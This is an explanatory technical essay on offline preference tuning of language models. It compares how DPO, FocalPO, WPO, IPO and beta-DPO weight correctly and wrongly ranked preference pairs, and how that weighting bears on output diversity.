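# How strongly offline preference tuning should favour pairs the model already ranks correctly, and what this does to the diversity of its outputs

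## Preference pairs, margins and the weight each pair receives

Offline preference tuning further trains a language model that can already answer questions and follow instructions, using a fixed set of preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled preferred and one labelled rejected. Human raters or another model supply the labels beforehand. The tuning is called "offline" because no new responses are sampled or labelled during training. It often comes after supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers, and before reinforcement learning, where it is rewarded for responses it generates itself. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the Instruct version of Olmo 3, a family of open language models, went through these three stages in that order, with roughly 260,000 pairs used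 for preference tuning.

How much each preference pair influences training depends on how the model currently orders the two responses. Researchers disagree about whether to give more weight to pairs the model already orders as the label does, or to pairs it orders wrongly or scores almost equally. The choice may also affect how varied the model's responses remain. The standard method, direct preference optimization (DPO), gives more weight to pairs ranked wrongly by its implicit reward, which is measured relative to a reference model.

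### From a comparison to a loss

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reprints some preference pairs from a set of dialogues that Anthropic released for training helpful and harmless assistants. One prompt asks "Is Austria a good place to take a vacation?" In the preferred response, the assistant begins with "Possibly" and then asks if it can ask some questions. The rejected response repeats the prompt word for word. Neither response answers the question well, but the label records only which is better, and training has to turn that judgement into a change in the model's probabilities.

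The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a numerical reward r, and that raters prefer response A to response B with probability

P(A over B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Only the difference counts. Rewards of 2 and 0 give a preference 88% of the time, and so do rewards of 102 and 100.

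Earlier methods fitted a separate reward model to the labels and then used reinforcement learning to maximise its reward, minus a penalty: β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the tuned model's distribution has moved from that of a frozen copy, the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both steps. The penalised problem has a known solution, in which the best model π gives response y to prompt x the probability

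π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

with Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels when one subtracts their rewards, which is fortunate, because computing it would mean summing over every possible response. The remaining term, β log(π/π_ref), is the implicit reward: a response scores well if the model has become more likely to produce it than the reference model was.

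Write y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one. The implicit reward margin of a pair is

u = β · ( log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) ).

The preference probability p = σ(u) is the probability the model gives to the labelled order, and the DPO loss on the pair is −log p. The model ranks the pair correctly when u is positive and incorrectly when u is negative.

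### The weight DPO already has

The gradient of the loss shows how much each pair counts. Differentiating −log σ(u) with respect to u gives −(1 − p). The reference model stays frozen, so only the tuned model's log-probabilities contribute to the derivative of u, and the gradient on one pair is

−β · (1 − p) · ( ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ).

The last bracket makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the factor 1 − p sets the strength of that change.

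| Margin u | Preference probability p | DPO's weight 1 − p | Loss −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

DPO therefore has a built-in weight that depends on the margin and favours misranked pairs. A pair at u = −2 counts about seven times as much as a pair at u = 2. This difference comes mostly from reducing the weight of correctly ranked pairs, which shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. A pair that starts at a weight of 0.5 and becomes misranked can at most double its weight, because no weight can exceed 1.

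Figures from Chen and colleagues give a feel for the sizes. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and recorded the loss on individual pairs at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, averaged over three runs. The Austria pair had a loss of 0.19, which corresponds to a p of about 0.83 and a weight of 0.17. A pair about bath toys for children had a loss of 2.2, so a p of about 0.11 and a weight of 0.89. The second pair carried five times the weight of the first and remained misranked. (The weight is not the whole pull. The size of the bracket matters too, and it varies from pair to pair.)

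Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version of their method without this weight can cause the model to degenerate. This is a reason to reduce a pair's weight as the model learns to rank it correctly, but it doesn't show that 1 − p is the best way to reduce it, or how much weight to give pairs that stay misranked.

β appears both in front of the gradient and inside p, a coupling that *LSC-DPO* (2026) makes explicit by treating β times the unscaled margin as the quantity on which DPO's behaviour depends. To bring a pair to u = 2, the preferred response must gain 20 more units of log-probability than the rejected one when β is 0.1, and 200 more when β is 0.01. With a small β, then, the weights stay close to one half for a long time, and the tilt towards misranked pairs is slight.

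When tuning starts from the reference model, every log-ratio is zero, so every pair has u = 0 and a weight of exactly one half, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out. The Austria pair and the bath-toy pair therefore started with the same u. Their values diverged during training, partly because of updates on other pairs, which change the same parameters. At the first step, a weight computed from u cannot distinguish the pairs that the model already ranks correctly, because it reflects only differences that training has produced. A weight computed from a separately trained reward model, as Rho (2025) proposes in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, can differ between pairs before the first update.

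### Two meanings of "ranked correctly"

The phrase can also mean that the model is more likely to produce the preferred response than the rejected one, with no reference model involved. This meaning is easy to confuse with the sign of u. Suppose the preferred response is longer and the log-probabilities are as follows.

| Response | Reference model | Tuned model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −120 | −118 | +2 |
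| Rejected | −100 | −108 | −8 |

With β = 0.1, the margin u is 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1, so p is 0.73 and the pair counts as correctly ranked, even though the tuned model is still e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely to produce the rejected response. A pair can also count as misranked when the model is more likely to produce the preferred response. If the preferred response's log-probability falls from −100 to −106 while the rejected one's falls from −120 to −121, then u = −0.5, although the preferred response is still millions of times more probable.

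Chen and colleagues define "ranking accuracy" as the share of pairs that raw likelihood puts in the right order, and "reward accuracy" as the share that implicit reward puts in the right order. They consider the raw order more important in practice because users receive samples from the model itself, not from its ratio to a reference model. That is a fair point, but raw likelihood also has a defect, because it tends to be lower for longer texts and preferred responses are usually the longer ones.

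How much the two orders can differ depends on the reference model. Let c be the log of the ratio of the reference model's probability for the rejected response to its probability for the preferred one. Chen and colleagues prove that the raw order is correct exactly when u is at least βc, or equivalently when the loss is at most −log σ(βc). In the table c is 20, so u would have to reach 2. For the Austria pair c was 0.28, and the recorded loss is well below the threshold for any β up to 1. For the bath-toy pair, whose preferred response is a very long list, c was 423. With β at 0.1, u would have to pass 42, and by then DPO's weight on the pair would be smaller than one in a quintillion.

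Even perfect training can leave the rejected response more probable than the preferred one. If a share α of raters prefer y⁺, the best achievable model has p = α, and Chen and colleagues show that it multiplies the reference model's odds of y⁺ over the rejected response by (α/(1 − α))^(1/β). With α = 0.8 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is 4¹⁰, about a million. In the example above, the reference model favoured the rejected response by a factor of e²⁰, nearly half a billion, so the optimal model would still produce it some 460 times as often as y⁺.

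Chen and colleagues study whether DPO corrects the raw order. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the factor p^γ to favour pairs the model already ranks correctly, but p measures the order by implicit reward. Evidence about one order therefore cannot be assumed to apply to the other.

### Output diversity

Output diversity is how much a model's responses vary, either within a prompt or across prompts. One measures it within a prompt by asking the same question many times and comparing the answers. Karouzos and colleagues draw 16 responses per prompt. One measures it across prompts by comparing answers to different questions. A model that gave a different answer to each question, but repeated that answer whenever the question was asked again, would have high diversity across prompts and none within them.

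Whether diversity rises or falls also depends on how it is measured. In the data of Karouzos and colleagues, a score for varied wording on a story-writing task rose from 0.23 for the untuned Olmo 3 model to 0.80 for its fully trained reasoning version, while the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, argues that the value of variation depends on the task, because variety helps in brainstorming, but if a model gives several different answers to a question about the capital of France, most of them are wrong. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore also measure variation among the correct responses alone.

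All of this is different from uncertainty about which of two responses is better, which p measures by comparing only those two responses, each relative to the reference model. Suppose a reference model gives each response in a pair a probability of 0.01 and spreads the remaining 0.98 over thousands of others. One tuned model gives the preferred response 0.02 and the rejected one 0.005, while another gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The ratio between the two responses is four to one in both models, so u, p and the DPO loss on this pair are identical (with β = 0.1, p is 0.53). Yet the first model still has nearly all its variety, and the second can produce only two responses. A p close to one half is therefore compatible with almost any degree of output diversity, and p alone can't show how a weight on pairs changes the whole output distribution.

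### Conservatism and exploration

Describing the choice of weight as a trade-off between conservatism and exploration can be ambiguous, because each word has at least three senses here and the senses of one do not correspond neatly to those of the other.

Conservatism can mean trusting pairs whose labels match the model's own ranking. Liu and colleagues do this with a factor that reduces the influence of pairs on which the implicit reward contradicts the label. Rho uses "conservative" to mean staying near the reference model, through a larger β. These two meanings can lead to opposite weights. Rho wants conservative treatment for easy pairs with a large reward margin, so that the model learns less from them, whereas someone who trusts agreement would have the model learn mainly from them. A third meaning is distrust of responses that the data barely cover. Chen and colleagues justify this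 by noting that other researchers have seen DPO lower the likelihood of both responses in a pair, and the lost probability must then go to unlabelled text outside the data.

Exploration may mean learning from pairs that contradict the model, which DPO already weights more heavily. It may also mean keeping many responses probable, which is output diversity. Conservatism, in the sense of staying near the reference model, helps with this second kind of exploration, and Rafailov and colleagues say the KL penalty is partly meant to preserve diversity. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook on generative models, explains that weakening the penalty by lowering β concentrates the tuned model on high-reward outputs and reduces diversity. However, the penalty can only preserve diversity that the reference model has, and Karouzos and colleagues found that in one Olmo 3 lineage supervised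 fine-tuning had removed most of it before DPO began.

In reinforcement learning, exploration normally means sampling new responses and learning from their rewards. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the term this way, and reports that when training makes a model's answers to solved questions less varied, its answers to unsolved questions become less varied too. Offline tuning cannot explore in this sense, because changing the weight on an existing pair does not give a rater a new response to judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, treats the absence of newly generated responses as a core difference between DPO and reinforcement-learning methods.

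The case for favouring correctly ranked pairs rests on conservatism, in the sense of trusting labels that agree with the model's ranking. The worry that misranked pairs are mislabelled rests on the same trust. The case for favouring misranked or close pairs rests on exploration, in the sense of learning from labels that contradict the model. Arguments for protecting diversity by other means aim to keep the model's outputs broad, either through a stronger penalty that keeps it close to the reference model or through fresh sampling, which is exploration in the reinforcement-learning sense. Conservatism in a second sense, distrust of responses the data barely covers, becomes relevant when a weighted update lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, because the lost probability may move to such responses.

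## The case for favouring pairs the model already ranks correctly

DPO weights each pair by 1 − p, so misranked pairs get most of the training signal. In a batch with 40 pairs at u = −2 and 60 at u = 2, the 40 misranked pairs receive 83% of the total weight. This makes sense if training then corrects them. Liu and colleagues, citing evidence from Chen and colleagues, argue that DPO seldom corrects them and that the model would learn more from pairs it already ranks correctly. They test this idea with their own loss, FocalPO.

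### Pairs whose order DPO leaves unchanged

Chen and colleagues set out to check a common belief, that preference tuning makes a model more likely to produce preferred responses than rejected ones. They took open models that had already gone through such tuning, among them Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO, and computed ranking accuracy on samples of 1,000 examples from common preference datasets. Most of the models scored below 60%. On the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a collection of instruction-following comparisons, four tuned models put the preferred response first on only 40 to 42% of pairs. Adjusting for response length raised this to 53 or 54%, which is still close to a coin toss. (UltraFeedback, one of the other datasets, makes the models look worse than they are, because there a model had to order four responses exactly, and guessing achieves that one time in 24.)

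The objective itself allows higher accuracy. Perfectly trained versions of the same four models would typically rank between 73% and 99% of pairs correctly, depending on the model and on whether one adjusts for length. The actual models fall short of this by 19 to 59 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B three times each with DPO on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. In the Pythia run they present in most detail, fewer than 10% of the pairs that began in the wrong raw order had switched to the right one by the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, although the training loss had fallen throughout. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only much later, when the model was well into overfitting.

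The threshold from the previous section explains how this can happen. If the reference model favours the rejected response by a log-ratio of c, the raw order switches only when u reaches βc. With β at 0.1, a pair with c = 10 switches when its loss falls to 0.31, and a pair with c = 50 only when its loss falls to 0.007. A smaller β raises the loss at which a pair switches, but the preferred response must still gain c more units of log-probability than the rejected one. Because c depends only on the reference model, one can compute before tuning how hard each pair will be to switch. Chen and colleagues found that the hard pairs were substantially longer than the easy ones, and that the easy ones generally had less ambiguous labels. Difficulty may therefore reflect the data as much as the weighting. A method called Selective DPO leaves out the hardest pairs.

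### Whether the finding carries over to the implicit reward

Liu and colleagues describe this result as a failure to correct wrong rankings "made by the implicit reward model prior to training". That can't be literally right, because every margin is zero before training. Chen and colleagues tracked the raw order, whereas FocalPO's weight depends on p. Papers that cite the finding tend to omit this distinction. *Rethinking DPO* (2025), for instance, lists it among DPO's known limitations only as difficulty in correcting inaccurate preference rankings.

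A pair with c = 50 and β = 0.1 stays in the wrong raw order until u reaches 5. If u is 4, Chen and colleagues count the pair as uncorrected, but FocalPO treats it as correctly ranked and leaves its weight almost unchanged. DPO gives this pair a weight of only 0.018. So if pairs like this one are the typical failures, the problem is that DPO gives them too little weight rather than too much.

There is some reason to think they are typical. Chen and colleagues report that the margin rose consistently during training in every group except the pairs whose correct raw order the model unlearned. In that group the two measures agree, because a pair that starts in the right raw order can end in the wrong one only if u falls below zero. FocalPO would then reduce the weight on pairs whose correct order DPO is undoing, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint about wasted effort. The bath-toy pair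 from the previous section was wrong by both measures, so the pairs that FocalPO gives less weight and the pairs that DPO fails to flip do overlap, though Liu and colleagues don't measure by how much.

A wrong raw order also isn't always a failure, since even the ideal model can leave the rejected response more probable. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) points out that DPO and penalised reinforcement learning have different target models in such cases, because the DPO loss still pushes towards the preferred response.

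Another result from Chen and colleagues is more favourable to FocalPO. They compared ranking accuracy with win rate on 500 responses from Pythia-2.8B at various points in training. Both rose at first, but as the model moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell, even though the test loss was still declining. They guess that pushing the margins too hard damages abilities the model acquired in pre-training. If so, failing to correct the ranking of more pairs may do little harm.

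The experiment by Chen and colleagues therefore motivates FocalPO but isn't evidence for it. It shows that DPO can lower its loss for a long time without changing the raw order of most misranked pairs, but it doesn't show that pairs with a negative u stay negative. A direct test would pick out the pairs with u below zero partway through training and count how many end above it. Without such a count, FocalPO has to be judged by its own results.

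### How FocalPO changes the weight

The name comes from *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a loss for training models to find objects in images. These detectors examine between 10,000 and 100,000 candidate locations per image, of which only a few contain an object. Each empty location contributes a small loss, but together they outweigh the losses from the objects. Lin and colleagues therefore multiplied the usual loss, −log p, by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the detector gives to the correct class. At γ = 2, their best setting, this cuts the loss a hundredfold when p = 0.9, but at most fourfold when p is below 0.5. They note that this is the opposite of a robust loss, which limits the influence of examples with large errors in case they are outliers.

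Preference data have no comparable flood of easy examples, and Liu and colleagues want something closer to the robust loss. They therefore reverse the sign of the exponent, which gives the loss

−(1 − p)^(−γ) · log p.

The factor now grows as the model becomes more confident in the labelled order. In practice this version often produced gradients that were not valid numbers. The likely reason is that a computer rounds 1 − p to zero for a very confident pair and then has to multiply infinity by zero. So they replaced the factor with p^γ, and the loss they actually use is

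−p^γ · log p.

They present this as an approximation and give no derivation. Both factors are larger at u = 2 than at u = −2, and by the same ratio. With a small γ, however, (1 − p)^(−γ) mainly raises the loss on confident pairs, whereas p^γ mainly lowers the loss on misranked ones.

What matters for training is the gradient. Since p changes with u at the rate p(1 − p), differentiating −p^γ log p gives a weight of

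p^γ · (1 − p) · (1 + γ log p)

in the place where DPO has 1 − p. The first factor is the intended one. The last appears because FocalPO differentiates p^γ along with everything else. Raising p on a misranked pair lowers −log p but also raises the factor in front of it, and the second effect cancels part of the first. If γ is large enough the last factor turns negative and the gradient reverses, which limits how strong the weight can be. Liu and colleagues set γ to 0.05, far from that point for ordinary margins.

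| Margin u | DPO | With (1 − p)^(−γ), γ = 0.05 | With p^γ, γ = 0.05 (FocalPO as used) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.874 | 0.708 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.466 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.126 | 0.118 |

FocalPO still gives a misranked pair at u = −2 six times the weight of a correctly ranked pair at u = 2, compared with 7.4 times under DPO. In the batch of 100 pairs, the 40 misranked ones get 80% of the total weight, down from 83% under DPO. FocalPO favours correctly ranked pairs only relative to DPO. It gives no pair more weight than DPO does, because neither p^γ nor the last factor can exceed 1.

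At γ = 0.05, FocalPO's weight peaks at a u of about −2.2, where the model gives the labelled order a probability of only 10%. Liu and colleagues, however, describe the curve as bell-shaped, with the highest weights for margins close to zero. As u falls below the peak, the weight declines, reaching 0.58 at u = −5, where DPO's would be 0.99. FocalPO therefore differs from DPO much more on badly misranked pairs than on mildly misranked ones. How much this matters depends on how widely the margins spread. For one of their two models, Liu and colleagues used a β of 0.01, which keeps margins small. FocalPO multiplies DPO's weight by 0.91 at u = −0.5 and by 0.95 at u = 0.5, so it changes the relative emphasis between such pairs by about 5%.

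### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues tuned two models, each for one pass over its data. They trained a supervised fine-tuned Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from several language models and whose labels come from GPT-4. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own responses, labelled by a reward model. The main tests were AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 instructions, and Arena-Hard, which has 500 harder prompts. In both, a GPT-4 model judges each response against a baseline response from GPT-4 Turbo (AlpacaEval 2) or an older version of GPT-4 (Arena-Hard). AlpacaEval 2 also gives a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers.

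| Win rate (%) | DPO | SimPO | FocalPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, AlpacaEval 2 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 49.8 |
| Llama-3, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 48.2 | 53.7 | 54.7 |
| Llama-3, Arena-Hard | 33.1 | 33.8 | 34.6 |
| Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | 18.6 | 21.4 | 20.1 |
| Mistral, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 20.6 | 21.5 | 22.5 |
| Mistral, Arena-Hard | 16.4 | 17.0 | 17.1 |

FocalPO beats DPO in all six rows. SimPO, a variant that drops the reference model and divides log-probabilities by length, beats FocalPO on Mistral's plain AlpacaEval win rate and trails it by a point or less in four of the other five rows. KTO and ORPO, two other methods, score lower throughout. Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. With 805 prompts, the choice of prompts alone gives a win rate a standard error of about 1.5 points, so most of these gaps are too small to be strong evidence of a real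 difference. The exception is the length-controlled gain of 6.5 points over DPO on Llama-3, though part of it probably reflects shorter answers, since the plain win rate rose by only 2.3 points.

FocalPO averaged higher than DPO on six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, by 0.3 points on Llama-3 (69.9 against 69.6) and by 1.8 on Mistral (62.7 against 60.9). But SimPO had the best average on Llama-3 (70.1), and both KTO (64.0) and ORPO (62.9) scored higher than FocalPO on Mistral. Mistral's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 38.8 before preference tuning to 31.8 with DPO and 33.0 with FocalPO.

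The experiment closest to the argument compares emphasis on correctly ranked pairs with emphasis on misranked ones. Liu and colleagues trained one model with the factor p^γ and another with the original factor (1 − p)^γ. The first did better than DPO and the second did worse. But they used γ = 0.05 for the first and γ = 1 for the second, so the resulting weights differ greatly in strength.

| Margin u | DPO | p^γ, γ = 0.05 | (1 − p)^γ, γ = 0.05 | (1 − p)^γ, γ = 1 |
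|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Weight at −2 divided by weight at 2 | 7.4 | 6.0 | 7.9 | 36 |

Liu and colleagues compared the columns with ratios of 6.0 and 36. We would expect the same result if large departures from DPO simply did harm in either direction. A fair test of direction would compare 6.0 with 7.9, or use a strong weight in both directions, and it would need several runs to detect such a small difference.

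SimPO offers an indirect check. Its loss subtracts a target margin m from the model's own margin u, which is the difference in length-adjusted log-likelihood between the two responses, with no reference model. Liu and colleagues observe that this subtraction already reduces the emphasis on misranked pairs. The weight becomes σ(m − u), so with m = 1, pairs at u = −2 and u = 2 get weights of 0.95 and 0.27, a ratio of 3.5. SimPO can therefore shift emphasis towards correctly ranked pairs considerably further than FocalPO does at γ = 0.05. SimPO also beats DPO, which is consistent with the argument, but the improvement could have other causes because SimPO also changes how the margin is defined.

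### The entropy bound

An appendix to the FocalPO paper connects the loss to entropy, and a reader might take this for a claim about diversity. The idea comes from work on the original focal loss, which tends to keep classifiers from becoming overconfident. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Explicit Regularisation and Dynamic Data Pruning* (2022) gives the standard inequality,

focal loss ≥ KL divergence − γ × entropy,

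where the divergence is between the true label and the prediction, and the entropy is that of the prediction. Training pushes the left side down, so it favours predictions that keep the right side low, and more entropy does that. The effect is visible in practice. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020), an image classifier's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, fell from 17.5% to 5.1% when the focal loss with γ = 3 replaced the ordinary one.

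For FocalPO, Liu and colleagues prove an inequality that points the other way:

FocalPO loss ≤ γ × entropy of p + (1 − γ) × DPO loss.

This is correct, but training already minimises the loss, so an upper bound on it is little help in predicting where training will lead. The loss can fall while the entropy rises, falls or stays the same. The bound is also sometimes looser than a simpler one. Because p^γ is at most 1, the FocalPO loss can never exceed the DPO loss, which for a pair at u = 2 gives a limit of 0.127, compared with the lemma's 0.139.

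The accompanying text is unclear about the effect on entropy. It says that FocalPO diminishes an implicit maximum-entropy regulariser in DPO, which would mean less entropy, but also that FocalPO makes the preference probabilities smoother and slightly increases entropy. The effect can be calculated directly for a simple case. Suppose 80% of raters prefer one response and the dataset contains both labels in that proportion. DPO's loss is lowest at p = 0.80, while FocalPO's, at γ = 0.05, is lowest at about 0.82. FocalPO's weight discounts the minority label, so the model becomes slightly more confident than the raters and the entropy of p falls a little.

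The entropy of p is not the same as output diversity, which Liu and colleagues don't measure. They evaluate whether a model's response beats a baseline's, and a model could win these comparisons while giving nearly the same answer every time.

### Favouring responses the model would write

WPO (weighted preference optimization) also gives some pairs less weight, but for a different reason. Offline pairs often come from other models, so DPO may train on responses that the model being tuned would hardly ever produce. *WPO* (2024) proposes to imitate sampling fresh responses from the current model by giving more weight to pairs that are probable under it. In its basic form, the weight is the typical per-token probability of the preferred response multiplied by that of the rejected one. If those are 0.6 and 0.5, the weight is 0.3, and if they are 0.3 and 0.2, it is 0.06. The weight multiplies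 the pair's DPO loss, which keeps its own factor of 1 − p.

WPO detaches the weight, so training treats it as a constant when taking the gradient. Otherwise, training could reduce the loss just by making both responses less probable. Because the weight is detached, WPO's gradient also has no counterpart to FocalPO's extra factor and can't reverse.

WPO weights a pair by how probable its two responses are taken together, regardless of whether the model agrees with the label. Since u depends instead on the difference between their gains, a badly misranked pair can still have a high WPO weight if both responses are probable under the model. WPO's weights also differ between pairs from the first update, when every u is still zero. The experiments in *WPO* suggest that the rejected response matters most, because weighting by its probability alone accounted for most of the improvement, while weighting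 by the preferred response's probability alone often did worse than DPO. It seems to help to stop lowering the probability of text that the model was already unlikely to generate, which is a reason to discount some pairs but not to favour correctly ranked ones.

Liu and colleagues cite WPO but don't compare FocalPO with it. On Mistral, WPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and FocalPO reached 22.5%, with the same DPO baseline score for both.

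WPO's weighting has a weaker theoretical basis than the idea of imitating fresh sampling suggests. For samples from one model to stand in for samples from another, each must be weighted by its probability under the second model divided by its probability under the first. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that WPO uses only the numerator, the probability under the current model. This would be correct only if the model that supplied the data gave every response the same probability, which no language model does. The paper still calls the weight a reasonable heuristic.

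Independent evidence is mixed and comes from speech rather than chat. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, tuned two speech models on pairs in which the preferred response was a real recording or the output of a stronger synthesiser, and the rejected one was the model's own. With real recordings and β at 0.1, CosyVoice got 3.9% of words wrong before tuning, 4.6% after DPO and 4.8% after WPO. GPT-SoVITS went from 9.5% to 18.1% after DPO, but only to 13.0% after WPO. Lowering β to 0.01 for CosyVoice raised its error rate to 29.8% with DPO and 25.6% with WPO. These are single estimates, but in this setting a tenfold change in β affected error rates far more than the choice between DPO and WPO.

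## The case for favouring pairs that are misranked or close

Raising a pair's margin from u = −1 to u = 1 corrects the order and lowers the DPO loss by 1.0. Raising it from u = 4 to u = 6 leaves the order unchanged and lowers the loss by 0.016. The log-probabilities shift by the same amount in both cases, but in the second the model learns almost nothing. The argument against favouring correctly ranked pairs, as FocalPO does, is therefore that the model learns little from pairs it already separates well and risks becoming overconfident, while close or misranked pairs contain the information it still lacks.

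DPO already favours misranked and close pairs, because it weights each pair by 1 − p. Four later methods try to favour them more strongly, and differ mainly in how they determine which pairs the model has already learned.

### Giving the margin a finite target

DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so if all raters prefer y⁺, a larger margin always lowers the loss. If raters disagree, the average loss is lowest at a finite margin, which is 1.4 when 80% of them prefer y⁺ and 4.6 when 99% do.

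Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that when the labels for a pair are unanimous, the best model under DPO gives the rejected response a probability of zero, however large β is. The penalty meant to keep the model near the reference model therefore no longer restrains it on that pair. Labels are often unanimous only because few people rated the pair. If 80% of raters prefer one response, three randomly chosen raters will all choose it about half the time, and with one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous. They argue that reinforcement learning with a separate reward model suffers less from this problem because, in practice, the reward model underfits and its rewards never become infinite.

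Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces DPO's logarithmic loss with a squared one. Up to a constant factor, the loss on a pair is

(u/β − 1/(2β))²,

which is lowest at u = 1/2, where p is 0.62. Past that point the gradient changes sign and pulls the two responses back together. The table compares the weights that follow from the two losses, each scaled so that a pair at u = 0 gets 1.

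| Margin u | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.76 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.24 | −3 |

β now does what it should. Suppose only two responses exist, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and everyone prefers the first. DPO's best model always produces the first, at any β. IPO's best model produces it 99% of the time when β is 0.1, 62% when β is 1, and 51% when β is 10. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the contrast by training small models that choose among three responses. When one response beat both others, DPO drove its probability to 1 at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference model if β was large. They ran no experiments on language models.

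*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) credits IPO with the same property, saying that the squared loss keeps the tuned model's log-ratios near those of the reference model, while DPO's loss on a finite dataset does not. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that this controls only the ratio between the two responses in a pair, so both could become far more or far less probable without changing the loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example in an appendix. If the reference model spreads its probability over three responses and the data compare only two of them, any model with the right ratio between those two minimises the loss, whether it gives the third a probability of 1% or 90%. Their proof that IPO has a single best model assumes that the data cover every response the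 reference model could give, which no dataset of text does. A finite target therefore limits how far two labelled responses move apart, but it can't by itself preserve the variety of the model's other responses.

IPO's target is also the same for every pair with a single label, whether 55% or 99% of raters would agree with the label. Rho describes this as too conservative for informative pairs. DPO's weight on a misranked pair has a ceiling, but IPO's grows without limit, and at u = −5 it is 11 times its value at u = 0. If the label on such a pair is wrong, IPO fits the error much more strongly than DPO does.

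### Letting the temperature follow the margin

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, keep DPO's loss and vary β instead. They based this on an experiment with Anthropic's dialogues, where the two responses in a pair are often close in quality. To create a second dataset with wider gaps, they replaced each rejected response with one from a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B. On the original pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate of Pythia-1.4B from 42% to 33%. On the wide-gap pairs, raising β tended to increase the win rate. They concluded that β should be small for close pairs, so that updates are bold, and large for wide-gap pairs, so that updates are cautious.

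Their first device sets β afresh for each batch:

β_batch = β₀ · (1 + k · (ū − u₀)).

Here ū is the average margin in the batch, u₀ is its running average over training so far, and k is a constant between 0 and 1. The margins are computed with the base value β₀. With β₀ = 0.1 and k = 0.5, a batch whose average margin is 1 above the running average gets a β of 0.15, and one that is 1 below gets 0.05.

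For a given state of the model, however, a larger β reduces a pair's weight in the gradient only if u is already above about 1.3. That weight is β · (1 − p), and a larger β raises the first factor but, on a correctly ranked pair, lowers the second. On closer pairs, a larger β makes the push stronger at first, but p approaches 1 after a smaller departure from the reference model, so the push also fades sooner. β-DPO therefore limits how far training goes more than it limits the size of each step.

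The second device is a filter that keeps 80% of each batch. It samples pairs at random, with weights that follow a bell curve centred on u₀, so a pair two standard deviations from the centre has 14% of the weight of a pair at the centre. Wu and colleagues regard pairs far above the centre as uninformative and pairs far below it as possible labelling errors. The filter therefore favours typical pairs, and its centre moves upwards as the average margin grows. Because it samples badly misranked pairs less often, β-DPO only partly supports the view that such pairs matter most.

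On Pythia-2.8B, the win rate was 51.5% for DPO, 53.4% with the filter alone, 55.2% with the varying β alone and 57.1% with both. GPT-4 judged the model's responses to Anthropic's dialogues against the preferred responses in the data. On a 410-million-parameter model, the filter helped more than the varying β. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025), which proposes a rival method, also finds that β-DPO beats DPO, by 1.3 to 3.7 points on three measures for Llama-3-Instruct and by 0.4 to 0.8 points for Mistral.

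Rho raises three objections. A batch usually mixes close and easy pairs, but they all get the same β. The filter discards pairs that may still be useful. The formula can also produce a negative β, which would train the model to favour rejected responses. In the example above, this would happen if a batch's average margin fell more than 2 below the running average. That is possible for a small or unusual batch, but Rho doesn't show how often it happens.

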